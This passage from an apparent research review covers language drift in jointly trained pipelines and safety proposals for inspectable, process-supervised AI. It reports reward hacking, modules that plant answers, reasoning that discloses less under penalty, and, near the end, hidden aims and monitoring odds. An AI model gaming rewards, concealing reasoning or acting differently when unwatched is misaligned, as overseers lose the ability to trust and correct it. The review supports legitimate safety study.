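The second model learned in the usual way from the correct German. The first learned by reinforcement, with a reward equal to the log-probability that the second model gave to the correct German. Lee and colleagues then added two terms to the reward:

$$R = \log p(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{English}) + \beta_2 \log p(\text{image} \mid \text{English}).$$

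The second term comes from a language model and favours text that looks like normal English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to photographs, and it favours text that identifies the right picture. The table gives BLEU scores, and the language model was trained on Wikipedia except where stated.

| Training on captions | English in between | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
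| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| The same, language model trained on captions | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Joint training without constraints raised the German score by 8.2 points and lowered the English score by 14.8 points, a drop of more than half. Most of the German gain did not require changing the English, since training only the second model raised the German score by 6.1 points. Letting the English change added the other 2.1 points.

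This loss of normal grammar and meaning is called language drift. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several more times. The second model's German translation still correctly described an older man looking at the table, but changed his jacket to a shirt. For a caption about a child on a rock, the first model's output began "a punk sitting". In one trained system, "punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The second model had learned to translate "punk" as *Kind*, the German for "child".

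The two constraints restored different kinds of words. On a separate set of sentences, adding the language model increased the first model's reproduction of articles and similar words from 57% to 72%, but of nouns only from 38% to 39% and of verbs from 17% to 18%. Adding the images raised nouns to 43% and verbs to 26%. A language model alone rewards a fluent sentence even when it is wrong, and it also introduced quirks such as stray quotation marks. With both constraints, Lee and colleagues did not find words like "punk" changing meaning.

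Both constraints also improved the German translations. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints narrow the search to grammatical messages related to the picture. Translating through English still seems to reduce quality, since a direct model of the same design, trained on French and German captions with no English in between, scored higher, at 30.73.

### Relearning the language at intervals

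Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found a way to limit drift without images or an extra language model. They start with two separately trained models, as before, and repeat this cycle:

1. Copy both models and train the copies together on the German result for a short time.
2. Have the copied French-to-English model translate a set of French sentences.
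3. Train the original French-to-English model for a limited number of steps to imitate those translations.
4. Train the original English-to-German model to work with the new English.

Because the imitation phase is short, the student learns regular patterns more easily than odd exceptions, so it tends to pick up the teacher's useful changes but not its strange usages. In most cycles, the student's English was more natural than the teacher's.

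Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points, from 15.7, but lowered the English score by 10.2 points. The new method raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score unchanged. Lu and colleagues trained the models by passing approximate gradients through the words, whereas Lee and colleagues had used reinforcement learning, so drift occurs with more than one training method.

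The method has to run throughout training. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycles partway and continued with ordinary joint training, the English immediately began to deteriorate while the German kept improving. Rare words caused trouble even with the cycles running. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), they report that the English the method produces fits human-written text less well than it should. They therefore combined the cycles with continued training on human examples.

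### Pipelines of language-model calls

Developers now often build cascades by calling a language model several times with different instructions, for example to write a search query, take notes on the results and answer a question. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a widely used framework for such pipelines. The framework can tune all the steps together to maximize a single score, usually the accuracy of the final answer.

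In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) used the framework to alternate between tuning the instructions and tuning the model's parameters. On questions that require two searches, a pipeline built on a Mistral model scored 17.2% untuned. Tuning only the instructions raised the score to 33.8%, tuning only the parameters raised it to 22.9%, and tuning the instructions, then the parameters, then the instructions again raised it to 37.6%. But with Llama 3, combined tuning scored 46.7%, no better than the 46.9% from tuning the instructions alone.

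Soylu and colleagues drew the training examples from the pipeline's own runs, keeping every run that ended in a correct answer. If a useless search preceded a lucky guess, the search went into the training data as an example of good searching.

Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, applied reinforcement learning to the same kind of pipeline. They ran the pipeline several times on each input, scored each final result, and gave that score to every call in the run. They then grouped matching calls from different runs and made the outputs from higher-scoring runs more likely. Averaged over three tasks and two models, accuracy was 66.3% without tuning, 70.0% with tuned instructions, 71.2% with reinforcement learning and 73.4% with both.

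None of these figures measures the gain over training each step separately on its own labels, because neither study had such labels. Ziems and colleagues read some of the intermediate text from cases where the trained pipeline had found more of the right documents than the untrained one, and some of it had become more accurate. For example, the untrained pipeline generated a note stating as fact that a sports field was named after the footballer Eli Manning, while the trained one generated a note that the search results did not mention this. These examples are encouraging, but they come only from cases where retrieval had improved, so they can't show whether the text usually stayed accurate.

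Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, measured this effect in two pipelines. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model reads a question and some passages and breaks the question into simpler ones, which a 0.5-billion-parameter model answers in order. The share of simpler questions that contained the final answer was 14% before reinforcement learning and 60% after. In those cases, the smaller model only had to copy the answer.

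The other pipeline finds a passage and answers a yes-or-no question from it. One question was whether two mountains, both in California, are in the same state. Cao and colleagues swapped in a passage that placed one of them in Nevada, which should change the answer to "no". Across such tests, the answering model's answers matched the passage 86% of the time before training and 54% afterwards, close to the 50.6% expected if the passage had no effect. The model had learned to answer from memory, which can help the final score when the search sometimes returns the wrong passage, but updating the documents would no longer change the answers.

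Accuracy rose during training in both pipelines, so the final score gave no warning. To counter the change, Cao and colleagues compare the model's predictions under its role instructions with its predictions under neutral ones. For each possible next token $v$ they compute

$$u(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{role}) - \log p(v \mid \text{neutral}),$$

and they penalize changes in this difference from its value before training. If the role instructions made the word "who" twice as likely as "where", relative to the neutral instructions, they should still do so afterwards, even if the model has become better at the task in general.

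With the penalty, the question-splitting model stayed close to its original behaviour, and 86% of the pipeline's gain in accuracy disappeared. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from planting answers. The true share could be somewhat lower, because the penalty may also block some legitimate learning, though their gradient analysis suggests that it mainly redirects training. They also deliberately made the second model very weak, which increases the pressure on the first model to answer the question itself.

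### Useful is not the same as true

The same mechanism is at work in all these systems. The final objective rewards an interface for being useful to the next stage, and it contains no term for whether the interface is true to its label. A simple argument shows how little the final objective constrains the meaning. Let $g$ be the first stage and $f$ the second, and let $\sigma$ be any reversible code, such as one that swaps "child" and "punk". If the first stage applies the code and the second stage undoes it, then

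$$(f \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ g) = f \circ g.$$

For every input, the final output is the same under the normal meaning and the swapped one, so training on the final output cannot favour the normal meaning. Separate training starts the system with the normal meaning, but joint training does nothing to preserve it. If the label leaves out something the task needs, or the next stage is weak, joint training favours changing the meaning.

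This also explains how UniAD could plan a reasonable path when its readable object detections were wrong, because the vectors it passed to the planner could carry information missing from the detections. Penalising the readable text does not necessarily help. Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty that reached a model's written reasoning reduced what the model disclosed there more than it changed the model's behaviour.

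### What it costs to hold the meaning in place

Designers can respond by adding a loss on the interface, freezing one of the stages, or restricting the interface to discrete symbols.

An interface loss works to the extent that it measures the right thing. In the translation experiments, a loss that combined grammar with a link to the picture did not lower final accuracy. A loss that ties the model to old data can lower it considerably. Lu and colleagues tested a method that keeps training the first model on its original translations alongside the joint task. With a low weight on the old data, the German score was close to their own method's, but the English drifted. A weight 50 times as high stopped the drift and left the English 1.2 points better than with their method, but the German was 3.6 points worse. The loss also needs labels, images or a reference model, and the choice matters. A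 language model trained on captions preserved the English of captions better than one trained on Wikipedia.

Freezing the first stage guarantees that its output keeps its meaning, because training cannot change that stage. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, freezing limited the German score to 22.37, compared with about 28 for joint training with both constraints. Freezing also does not guarantee that the next stage will use the output. The search tool in Cao and colleagues' pipeline was frozen and still returned passages of ordinary text, but the answering model learned to ignore them.

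Discrete symbols limit how much information an interface can carry, but they don't fix what the symbols mean. "Punk" is a discrete word, and a planted answer is readable English. The speech system that turned sound into mixtures of ordinary tokens likewise carried the speaker's emotion in unrelated word fragments. Text is still easier to check than scores or vectors, because a person can see that "a punk sitting" is a strange description of a toddler. Planted answers are also easy to find once someone looks for them.

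Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They define drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human language to the model's output, including both the reasoning and the answer. They prove that reinforcement learning on correct answers puts no limit on drift, whereas training on fixed examples does. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

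The second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the divergence it uses to measure drift can be large even when the model writes nothing unusual. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$. The wrong answers alone contribute about $0.1 \ln(0.1/\varepsilon)$ to the divergence, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. A model that reasoned in plain English and was always right would count as having drifted infinitely far. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept the human reasoning but reached the right answer would be using the words in a different sense.

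Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more informative about practice. When a task was new to the model, reinforcement learning produced more drift than training on examples, and separate runs from the same starting point produced models that used language differently. They also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. Penalizing the mixing made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance. How much performance is lost by keeping a model readable has to be measured for each task, and Sullivan and Koller say that some tasks may require very little drift to reach a good score.

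## Safety proposals that build AI from inspectable stages

Some AI safety proposals call for building capable systems from stages that people can understand and check. The stages would not be trained together on the final result, so that the interfaces between them stay true to their labels, even if that lowers the final score. The relevant experiments involve summaries, question answering and school mathematics, which are much milder problems than the ones the proposals are meant to solve.

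### Ought's argument

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), the non-profit machine learning lab Ought argued for process-based systems, which divide a task into steps that people understand and supervise directly. Ought placed these at one end of a spectrum, with outcome-based systems, which learn end to end from how good their final results are, at the other.

For question answering, a process-based system might use one network to write search queries, another to extract relevant passages and a third to condense the answer, each trained separately on human examples or ratings. OpenAI's WebGPT falls between this approach and end-to-end training, because it learned to write search queries from ratings of the final answers.

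A system can have stages without being process-based. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But its developers trained all three together to find rewarding moves, so the training did not require that network to represent the game in a way a person could follow.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the near term, people need help with tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, where results arrive too late to train on. People can still judge whether a step is sound.
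2. In the long term, any measure of results is only a stand-in for what people want. A capable enough system trained on that measure will eventually raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions, if that is easier than doing the job. Building each component to fill a role that people understand may avoid this.
3. Both approaches tend to lock in once established, but outcome-based training more strongly. Developers can almost always improve a given metric by training the parts together, and the parts soon stop making sense on their own.
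4. Nobody knows yet which approach will produce the most powerful systems, so developers should learn to build process-based ones now.

The near-term claim depends on reducing long tasks to short ones that each make sense independently, which Ought calls the fundamental problem. Ought attempted this with Elicit, an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. About 1,500 people a month were using Elicit when Ought described its plans for 2022.

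Ought supports the lock-in claim by pointing out that end-to-end networks had replaced staged systems in vision and language processing. Cascades have since regained the lead in speech translation, although their stages are themselves large networks trained end to end.

### AI services, open agencies and guaranteed safe AI

Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many specialized services instead of one agent with its own goals. One service might translate, another design circuits, and a third develop new services. Ought places this idea between supervising process and supervising outcomes, because each service has a clear role but learns from its results.

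In 2023 Drexler described an "open agency," in which AI models and people divide the work of a large task. Some models propose plans and others criticize them. People choose a plan, further models carry out limited pieces of it, and others compare the results with the predicted ones.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a system by its safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model, which describes how the system could affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier. The verifier must show that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or put a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

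| Proposal | Stages | Who checks them | What developers train jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based systems | Small reasoning tasks, such as searching and summarizing | People, or models trained to judge as people do | Ideally nothing |
| AI services | Services with separate roles | Developers and users, mainly by results | The parts within each service |
| Open agencies | Proposing, criticizing, choosing, acting, assessing | People, helped by critical models | The parts within each model |
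| Guaranteed safe AI | World model, specification and verifier, alongside the AI system | The verifier checks the AI system; people have to vouch for the rest | Possibly the entire AI system |

Guaranteed safe AI differs most from Ought's approach. Its definition doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system reaches its decisions, so developers could train that system end to end. People must instead be able to trust the world model and the specification.

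### Does the decomposition cost performance?

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran a large test of process-based training in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. People took over 12 hours on average to read a book, so rating summaries of entire books would have been very slow. Wu's team at OpenAI instead cut each book into about 200 pieces, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each piece. The same model then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, repeating this until one remained, usually after three rounds of combining.

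People wrote or compared summaries at each level, judging them only against the text the model had received. Reinforcement learning rewarded each summary separately, with no reward passing between levels. The system was therefore process-based in Ought's sense, although a single model did all the steps.

The team tested it on 40 popular books from 2020, with two people reading each book. Ratings ran from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15% of the time, but their average rating was well below that of human summaries. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

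Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors building up. An important detail has to be kept through four rounds of summarizing to appear in the final summary. The upper levels also received summaries unlike those they were trained on, and further training on the bottom level generally improved the level above. Some of the drop may come from the raters, because only those judging the final summary had read the book.

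These results don't measure how much decomposition reduced the quality of the summaries, because the team had no model that summarized a whole book in one step for comparison. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) came closer to such a comparison in *Iterated Decomposition*. At Ought, they worked on questions that Elicit's users ask about medical trials, such as whether a trial used a placebo and what it was. Elicit's existing two-step method picked the most relevant paragraph, then had a language model answer from it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

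| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 trials) | What was it? (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing two steps | 71 | 25 |
| Paper's text in a single prompt | 69 | 30 |
| Improved decomposition | 98 | 65 |
| Keyword rules | 94 | 10 |

The improved version asked about a placebo in every paragraph and combined the answers. It easily beat the single prompt, but on the simpler question a few keyword rules did too. On a set of questions about language-processing papers, a decomposition developed for a different medical task raised accuracy from 38% to 69%. Better paragraph selection accounted for 17 of those 31 points and worked examples in the prompt for the other 14, so the extra stages explained only part of the gain. One added stage, which discarded redundant paragraphs, lowered accuracy at listing a trial's treatment groups from 78% to 70%.

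Decomposition helped here partly because the language models of 2022 handled long documents badly. Reppert and colleagues wrote that process supervision was ahead because models were weak, and they expected outcome-based training to overtake it unless the tools improved.

Results differed for a stronger model answering short questions. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a model related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model got 86.0% right when it reasoned step by step before answering, and 85.6% when it split each question into sub-questions and answered them one after another in the same context. It got 81.8% when it answered each sub-question in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, which was still better than the 79.7% it scored with worked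 examples but no reasoning. Separating the steps therefore lowered accuracy by about four points, and the drop appeared on all four question sets.

### Feedback on steps and feedback on results

Step-by-step supervision is different from decomposition. Trainers can give feedback on each line of a solution that a single model writes in full. Most research on supervising steps has worked this way, usually for mathematics.

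*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics problems. Some models received feedback on steps by learning to imitate solutions written by people. Others wrote their own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer. Each model then wrote 96 solutions to a problem and chose a final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, a second network trained to score solutions. People checked the reasoning in solutions that had reached the right answer.

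| Training and selection | Wrong answers, % | Right answers with faulty reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions, majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers, reward model trained on results | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions, reward model trained on results | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions, reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Both kinds of training produced about equally good final answers, but the quality of the reasoning differed more, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the difference.

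In school mathematics, at least, feedback on final answers can teach a model a good deal about the steps. The predictions of a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right matched people's labels for the steps more closely than they matched its own training labels. Using such a model as the source of reward reduced faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, with no human solutions beyond five examples in the prompt.

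In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 for the steps in 75,000 solutions. They trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score each solution. When the reward model chose among many solutions from a model based on GPT-4, 78.2% of its choices were correct. On 234 questions from recent exams, 72.9% were correct, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

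Those two reward models had different training data. In a better-matched experiment, smaller reward models learned from identical solutions, and those trained with feedback on each step still performed clearly better. Lightman and colleagues call this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But they used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model had no chance to learn how to fool the reward model.

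### Why DeepSeek trained on results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the opposite approach. During the reinforcement learning of its first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed a simple format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that trained the model, said it left the reasoning unsupervised because human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

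The lab had also tried reward models for steps, and gives three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labels from people do not scale.
- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the trained model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to fix this costs more computing power.

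The third objection applies to any learned reward model, including one trained on results, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds for its reasoning tasks. DeepSeek concedes that step-trained models rank finished solutions well, which is what Lightman's team used them for, so the two findings are compatible.

*Stop Summation* (2025) gives examples of reward hacking. When training added up the rewards for each step, a model learned to write a lot of thinking and neglect the solution. If every harmless step earns 0.9, twenty steps earn 18 and five earn 4.5, whether or not they solve anything. Judging a solution by its worst step removes that incentive, since both solutions would earn 0.9. But with other settings, the model learned to put everything into one enormous step, or to write meaningless steps that the reward model scored highly. The remedy for the meaningless steps was a check on the final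 answer.

Step-level feedback had a narrower role by 2026. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate reward models trained on step-level feedback gave strong reasoning models little or no benefit and could do worse than a majority vote. *VeriGate* (2026) says such reward models make learning more efficient but warns against using their scores directly as rewards. Researchers have also applied step-level feedback to new subjects, such as laboratory protocols in *BioPRM* (2026).

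Other work aims for the same benefit without human labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary code to check each step against a declared format. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether whole solutions are right, and its judgement of individual steps improves as a by-product. This second approach gives little support to Ought's near-term claim, which concerns tasks where nobody knows the right result in time to train on it.

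### Can a person judge each step?

Even in mathematics, labelers needed help judging solutions. Lightman's team gave its labelers the correct final answers, because these sometimes cleared up the labelers' misunderstandings, and hired only those who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of test problems. Uesato and colleagues showed their labelers a reference solution for each problem and still discarded about 20% of the labels because labelers disagreed or the problems were ambiguous. The 12.4% figure for faulty reasoning in the table is an average over raters. It would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

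These were problems for schoolchildren. A step in a long-range forecast or in AI research would be much harder to judge, and there would be no answer key to check the final result against.

Defenders reply that a hard step can be divided again, and that people can use AI tools to help them. Wu's experiment partly supports this, since labelers could assess a summary of several chapters in minutes by reading summaries of the parts. But they couldn't detect errors in those summaries. Automated checks are more reliable where they apply. A program can confirm that a step returned a date, but usually not that the date is right.

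### Does the readable step determine the outcome?

Inspecting a step helps little if the system would have given the same answer without it. Radhakrishnan's team tested for this in two ways with each method of reasoning. They inserted mistakes into the written reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. They also added misleading hints to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

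| Method | Answers changed by inserted mistakes, % | Change in accuracy with misleading hints, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Sub-questions in one context | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 33.6 | −3.6 |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts did best both at making the answer depend on the reasoning and at resisting hints. A hint in the original question can't affect the answer to a sub-question if the model doesn't see the hint. Asking the sub-questions in a single context made the answer depend more on the reasoning, but it made the model even more susceptible to hints.

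Two-thirds of the answers stayed the same even with separate contexts, possibly because some of the inserted mistakes did not matter to the answer. The model may also have ignored the sub-answers. As Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge, it could do so because the last step still included the original question.

Reppert's team state the condition for ruling this out. If one call writes the reasoning and a second call has nothing else from which it could solve the task, the reasoning must be part of what caused the answer. In the notation used earlier, with $X$ for the question, $T$ for the readable step and $Y$ now for the system's answer, the design enforces

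$$X \to T \to Y$$

and allows no direct route from $X$ to $Y$. This has a price, because anything missing from $T$ is lost. It also fixes only the route and not the meaning of $T$, so it would not prevent leakage or language drift if developers trained the two calls together.

### Can acceptable stages add up to harm?

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but a model given only a short extract summarized it as a marriage proposal, which was a reasonable reading of the extract. A summary at the next level that repeated this error would be faithful to its input, so a labeler checking that step would have no reason to object, even though the finished summary would be wrong about a central event.

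More serious harm could arise in the same way. Suppose a shop uses one stage to find customers who rarely compare prices, a second to estimate the most each would pay, and a third to write a personal offer. Each stage has an ordinary commercial purpose and may work perfectly, but together they overcharge the people least likely to notice.

In an open agency, critics and people examine the whole plan before anyone acts on it, which helps if the harm is visible in the plan. Ought envisages another part of the system reviewing the reasoning behind each proposed action, but this reviewer would have to look beyond the action's local role to catch the overcharging. Guaranteed safe AI addresses the problem most directly, because its specification covers the combined effects of everything the system does.

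That guarantee is only as good as the world model, which is supposed to cover every effect relevant to the specification. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of a violation is at most $p$ if the world model is adequate, and the probability that it is inadequate is $\delta$. Then

$$P(\text{violation}) \le p + \delta.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, the overall limit is still about 1%, and almost all of that risk is in the part that people have to check. Someone also has to write "do not overcharge people" precisely enough for a verifier to test.

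### Pressure to train the stages together

Ought's answer to the lock-in problem is that an advanced process-based system could protect itself. If one part proposed a change that improved results but made the system harder to understand, another part would reject it. Ought admits that this makes process-based systems much less stable than outcome-based ones. A reader commenting on Ought's post asks why the people running such a system would include that rule when they would be under strong pressure to train everything for the final metric.

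Developers face real pressure to give up control over intermediate stages for better performance. The language-model pipelines described earlier became more accurate with joint training even as one module took over another's work, and DeepSeek achieved its results by not constraining the model's reasoning.

The same comment suggests a better reason why stages might remain in use: many products could share the cost of training reusable modules. A robot arm, for example, could use a general vision network and a general movement network that communicate through a list of objects, and other products could use the same networks. Suppose training the shared modules costs 100 units and adapting them to each product costs 1, while training a dedicated end-to-end system for each one costs 20. The modules are cheaper once six products share them.

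Evidence from other fields supports this to some extent. Teams in speech translation could add a better language model to a cascade without retraining the rest. However, a large model trained end to end can be reusable too, as the robot policies that transfer between arms suggest. Staged systems may also be expensive to run. The debugging tool that Reppert's team built has to handle programs that make hundreds or thousands of calls to a language model. The team suggests reducing the cost through distillation, which can mean training one model to imitate the whole program. However, a model that goes straight from question to answer no longer has steps to inspect.

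Cheap modules would not necessarily be process-based. If developers train each module on outcomes, the system is closer to Drexler's services, where the connections between parts are readable but nobody fully understands the parts themselves. Ought would accept less than the ideal, arguing that the world would probably be in good shape if the most advanced systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of training on outcomes.

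### Finding faults, correcting them and ruling out hidden aims

There is good evidence that inspecting stages helps developers find the faulty ones. Reppert's team examined the 14 trials that Elicit's method had wrongly classified and found that, in every case, the first step had missed the paragraph that stated most clearly that there was a placebo. On a related question, about how many participants had followed their treatment, supplying the right paragraphs by hand raised accuracy from 53% to 77%. The team learned from this that they should work on paragraph selection first, and that the second step also had faults. Logs from the TiPToP robot also helped identify faulty stages.

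In these cases, however, the developers already knew the right answers, so they could see from the results that something had gone wrong and then read the steps to find where. For the long-range questions that Ought most wants to help with, someone would have to notice the fault by reading the steps alone.

There is less evidence for correcting a stage while the system is in use. A person reading one of the book summaries can trace a doubtful claim down through the tree to the original passage and fix any error. The direct measurements come from simulated corrections to the X-ray and bird classifiers. These corrections improved predictions, but by less when the concept scores leaked information beyond the concepts themselves.

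None of these experiments tests whether inspection can rule out hidden aims. Reppert's team and others worry that a model might behave well in training and differently once deployed. In most of the proposals, each stage is a neural network, and its readable inputs and outputs do not reveal everything it might do. If a stage misbehaved on one input in a million, reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen steps would have about a 1% chance of seeing it do so. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 3 million steps, and they would also have to recognize the misbehavior when they saw it.

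Ought argues that dividing the work into stages should lower the risk without eliminating it, because a stage with little computing power, little memory and a narrow view of the task is less able to hide knowledge or carry out a plan. The argument is plausible but depends on keeping the stages small. Developers who want better results will be tempted to use the most capable model available for every stage, and a stage that could do the entire task alone has ample capacity to hide knowledge or carry out a plan.
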